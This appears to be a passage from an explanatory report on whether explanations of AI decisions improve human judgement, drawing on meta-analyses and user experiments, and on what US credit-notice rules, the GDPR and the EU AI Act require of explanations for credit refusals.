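Individual experiments disagree, so researchers have combined their results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analysed 33 studies from 27 articles. It measured effect size with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

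| Comparison | Effect on performance (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first row shows the combined benefit of the advice and the explanation, and the second shows the benefit of the explanation alone. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise the average by less than one point. Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so replacing feature attributions with counterfactuals or similar past cases would probably not be enough to improve decisions.

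Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies for their effect on appropriate reliance rather than accuracy. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so these results may not apply to doctors or loan officers making decisions in their own fields.

Whether people learn from their results may matter more than whether they get explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro and others had collected in 2024. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

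When people received explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.48 worse. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. These comparisons are with the better partner alone, not with people given the same advice without explanations, so the negative figure does not mean that explanations harmed people's decisions.

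Feedback could help an officer learn which explanations accompany bad advice. After seeing several applicants like D default, the officer might distrust approvals that depended on a phone. But lenders wait months or years to learn who repays, and they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The evidence on feedback is also correlational, since none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received it. Bansal and colleagues gave their participants feedback after each review, and adding explanations to the confidence score still didn't improve decisions.

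### Explanations that let people check the answer

Information overload and misplaced trust explain some of these failures. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a more general reason: most explanations do not help people check whether the AI's answer is correct. A list of influential inputs describes how the model reached its answer, but the same list could accompany a right or wrong answer.

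One of their examples is a maze. An AI states whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and a person decides whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws a route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. This can produce complementary performance even if the AI is less accurate than the person, who can accept the routes that work and spend time only on the other mazes. If the drawn route does cross a wall, however, another route may still exist.

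Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check.

| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | All 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, all of which also achieved it with only the AI's recommendation and confidence |

The five successes included mazes, trivia questions and questions that people could answer from Wikipedia. The failures included loan decisions, predictions of reoffending and the treatment of sepsis. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies reported their results. The pattern also partly reflects a difference between tasks, because a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle a factual question but no sentence in a loan application can prove that someone will repay.

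If this view is right, fidelity matters less for some decisions than its advocates suggest. A valid route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, whether or not the AI found the route that way. Fok and Weld conclude that fidelity is largely irrelevant to how accurately people make decisions with an AI's advice, though they accept that it may matter for finding faults in a model.

The officer in the last row of the loan table is a partial exception. That officer cannot check whether D will repay, but can recognise a bad reason for approving the loan if the explanation faithfully mentions the phone and the officer knows that phones do not affect repayment. Fok and Weld allow for such cases, but consider them the best outcome that a list of influential inputs can offer. People also have to notice the bad reason, and many participants in the other experiments did not.

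An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the AI's advice is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, found that such explanations reduced the accuracy of people and AI working together. Participants also learned flawed ways of doing the task, which affected their performance after the AI's help ended. A trainee loan officer who is given a made-up reason for approving C's loan could make the right decision about C and still apply that reason to later applicants.

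### Asking people to decide first

Some researchers have tried asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, instead of changing the explanation. This may make people examine the case more carefully. That would fit the third apartment experiment, in which people estimated the prices first and the readable formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. An earlier study by Buçinca and others found that deciding first reduced over-reliance on the AI.

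Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this with 300 people, using the same task of predicting which students would graduate. Half decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and half saw it immediately, with or without an explanation. Deciding first increased over-reliance in this task. Explanations raised reported trust only among people who had decided first, so a result from one procedure may not hold for the other. Reported trust was only weakly related to how often people followed the AI, so a lender could not judge its officers' reliance on the model by asking how much they trusted it.

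## Which criteria the law requires

Most of the experiments on decision-making tested whether explanations help the people who use an AI system's advice. The law requires explanations mainly for the people the decisions affect, so that lenders find it harder to discriminate and applicants can contest a refusal. The rules already favour some of the five criteria, so a lender can't choose freely among them. Both the United States and the European Union regulate refusals of credit, so A's case can be judged under each system.

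### Principal reasons in the United States

The duty to explain a refusal of credit comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough.

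The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official interpretation of the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which is the same sort of factor as the phone.

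However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A's notice could therefore list "income" and "type of phone" without adding that a recent phone was worth 3 points or would have been enough for approval.

The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help. It accepts various ways of choosing the reasons and describes two. Both find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the second uses the average of all applicants. The table applies both methods to A, with two readings of "slightly above".

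| Comparison group | Income shortfall | Savings shortfall | Phone shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored exactly 10 (C) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scored 10 or 11 (B, C and D) | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| All ten applicants | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the notice lists income and the phone under the second and third rows. Under the first row, it lists income and savings and leaves out the phone, as in the earlier example. A real lender would have many applicants near the threshold, and some would probably have passed because of a phone. But the CFPB does not define "slightly", so a lender has some room to choose a group that keeps an embarrassing factor off the notice.

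The duty also applies when a person makes the decision. If A had passed the score and a loan officer had then refused the loan, the reasons would have to come from what the officer actually reviewed. Listing the factors that lowered someone's credit score is not enough either. Another law requires the lender to disclose those factors, but the CFPB points out that they do not explain the lender's own decision.

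Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes in the history of these notices. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain their decisions. This requires fidelity, because otherwise a lender that refused someone for an unlawful reason could state a harmless one. The other purpose is to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct a mistake in their records. This is close to actionability, but the official interpretation does not require lenders to tell applicants how to succeed.

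### Federal guidance on complex models

Shanklin and colleagues summarise the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as saying that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, covered the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

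The withdrawn document spelled out that lenders must give accurate reasons when they use complex models to refuse credit. Lenders still have to do this, because the withdrawal did not change the Act, the regulation or the official interpretation.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amended rule took effect on 21 July and removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The notice requirements stayed the same. A could still learn about the phone bonus from a notice, but if the bonus mostly benefited one ethnic group, that effect alone would no longer breach Regulation B, though other laws might still apply.

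Bank regulators have separate guidance on how banks should test their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third agency, replaced the 2011 version in April. It mentions interpretability measures as one way to check a model's design when examining the underlying theory is less practical. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative AI, and states that regulators will not criticize banks merely for failing to follow it. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

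A lender with a complex model therefore has to work from the general rule on notices. Both of the CFPB's suggested methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a points system. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so the lender has to find another way to determine the principal reasons.

### A procedure from Wells Fargo

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed such a method, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues use the method to ask how far the law determines what counts as a faithful notice. The procedure has four steps.

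1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. To do this, switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and average each factor's effect over every possible order.
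4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

This is a version of the game-theoretic method behind SHAP, with one approved profile as the baseline. For the lender's formula, each factor's share is the difference between the approved profile's points and A's points for that factor, so the choice of profile can determine whether the phone appears in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law supports a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approved it. The CFPB's first method uses people at or just above the passing score, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know the distance to that score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile of every input. Among the ten applicants, that profile would have about 7 income points,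 4 savings points and a recent phone, for a score of about 14. With that profile as the reference, the phone would matter at least as much as income in A's refusal, although A needed only 10 points.

The law gives much less guidance on factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit enquiries by 2.5.

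| Factor | Share under the procedure | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. This is a weakness of the procedure if notices are supposed to educate people and expose errors.

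Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work either. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight. The regulation requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Wells Fargo ranking must justify it on other grounds. They examined only two of the procedure's choices and left how it assesses and combines comparisons for later work.

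### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

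An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check that this information was accurate.

The Court of Justice held, without adopting this list, that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company must give this explanation even when the system is complex.

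The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Wachter and colleagues had proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation eight years earlier. But the explanation must also let people understand which of their data the company used. A lender that told A only about the three missing savings points would hide its use of the phone. The lender's formula might be an acceptable explanation by itself, since the Court objected to complex formulas and this one fits on a single line.

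The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant, and the German and English ones can refer to both intelligibility and value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It saw an explanation as useful mainly for expressing one's point of view and contesting the decision. An explanation that serves those purposes may not help someone qualify next time.

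Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The lender could therefore keep a secret formula from A, but would have to let an authority or court examine it.

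This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer had weighed A's whole application and treated the score as minor evidence, the right would probably not apply, but the American duty to give reasons would.

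### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider that develops a system from the deployer that uses it, but a lender that builds its own model is both.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions, which go to the deployer rather than directly to A. The instructions cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

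Article 86 gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so A could use this right even if a loan officer had the final say. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

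The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would not cover the lender's scoring formula if a manager had chosen the points by hand. It might cover the formula if the lender had used machine learning to derive the points from past loans.

Article 13 does not yet apply to credit scoring. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744. The business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the systems whose duties now begin on 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and says the delay allows time to publish technical standards.

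It is less clear whether Article 86 has been postponed. It creates a duty for deployers, and Data Protection Report describes deployers' obligations as postponed. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, and its chapter was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Someone refused credit in December 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

### The rules against the five criteria

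The table scores each rule by its wording or, for the first two, by its official interpretation.

| Criterion | US notices | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Partly: reasons must be "specific" | Yes: "concise, transparent, intelligible" | Yes, for the deployer: "to interpret a system's output" | Yes: "clear and meaningful" |
| Fidelity | Yes: "factors actually considered or scored" | Yes: "procedure and principles actually applied" | Partly: information "relevant to explain its output" | Partly: "main elements of the decision taken" |
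| Transparency | No: only "principal reasons" | Partly: an authority or court can see "allegedly protected information" | Yes, as disclosure to the deployer: "instructions for use" | Partly: the system's role in the "decision-making procedure" |
| Causality | In the model: "actual reasons for denial" | In the model: whether "a variation in the personal data" would change the result | No | Partly: "the role of the AI system" |
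| Actionability | Little: no need to say "how or why" a factor counted | For a challenge: "to contest the decision" | For the deployer: "use it appropriately" | For a challenge: people should be "able to exercise their rights" (recital 171) |

The American rule requires fidelity and little else. A bare list of factors may comply, even if the applicant cannot work out what to change. The GDPR requires both fidelity and interpretability, so a company has to simplify its account while still describing the procedure it used. The AI Act's articles address fidelity to the model less directly, although an explanation that misstated the main elements of a decision would hardly be meaningful.

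No rule in the table requires the stated factors to cause repayment. The CFPB expressly allows for reasons whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear. So a lender could use the phone bonus and still comply with the American notice rule, provided it disclosed the phone when that was a principal reason. Requiring lenders to have better reasons for refusing people, rather than to report their reasons honestly, would take a different kind of law.

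### Do the rules ask for the impossible?

Rao concludes that regulators cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities with explanations that are both readable and almost error-free. Rao also suggests that some current regulatory proposals implicitly require standards that are mathematically impossible to meet.

This would be a serious objection to a law that required a short explanation to reproduce a complex model's output for every possible applicant. Rao defines an explanation as a function that takes the same inputs as the model and approximates its outputs, and measures error across those inputs. A notice that lists "income" and "type of phone" is not an explanation in this sense because it makes no predictions, but it is accurate if those were the main factors in A's refusal.

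The GDPR comes closest to requiring a general account, because it covers the procedure and principles behind a decision. But the Court of Justice held that a full description of the steps is not an adequate explanation, so it cannot have expected companies to give a completely faithful account in a few sentences. The rules require accurate reasons at a chosen level of detail, and Rao's theorem does not show that this is impossible.

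An accurate notice can still be almost useless to the applicant. Suppose a lender's model rejects someone because of 200 small shortfalls of equal size. A notice listing four of them would account for 2% of the total shortfall, and none of the four would be a principal reason in any ordinary sense. Grouping related inputs, as the Wells Fargo procedure does, would help only if the shortfalls fell into a few recognisable groups.

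Rao's conclusion also depends on AI capabilities being unrestricted, and these rules restrict them. The American duty to give specific reasons has no exception for complex models, and the Court of Justice expressly refused to make such an exception in EU law. A lender that cannot explain its refusals adequately has to find a better way to explain them or use a simpler model.
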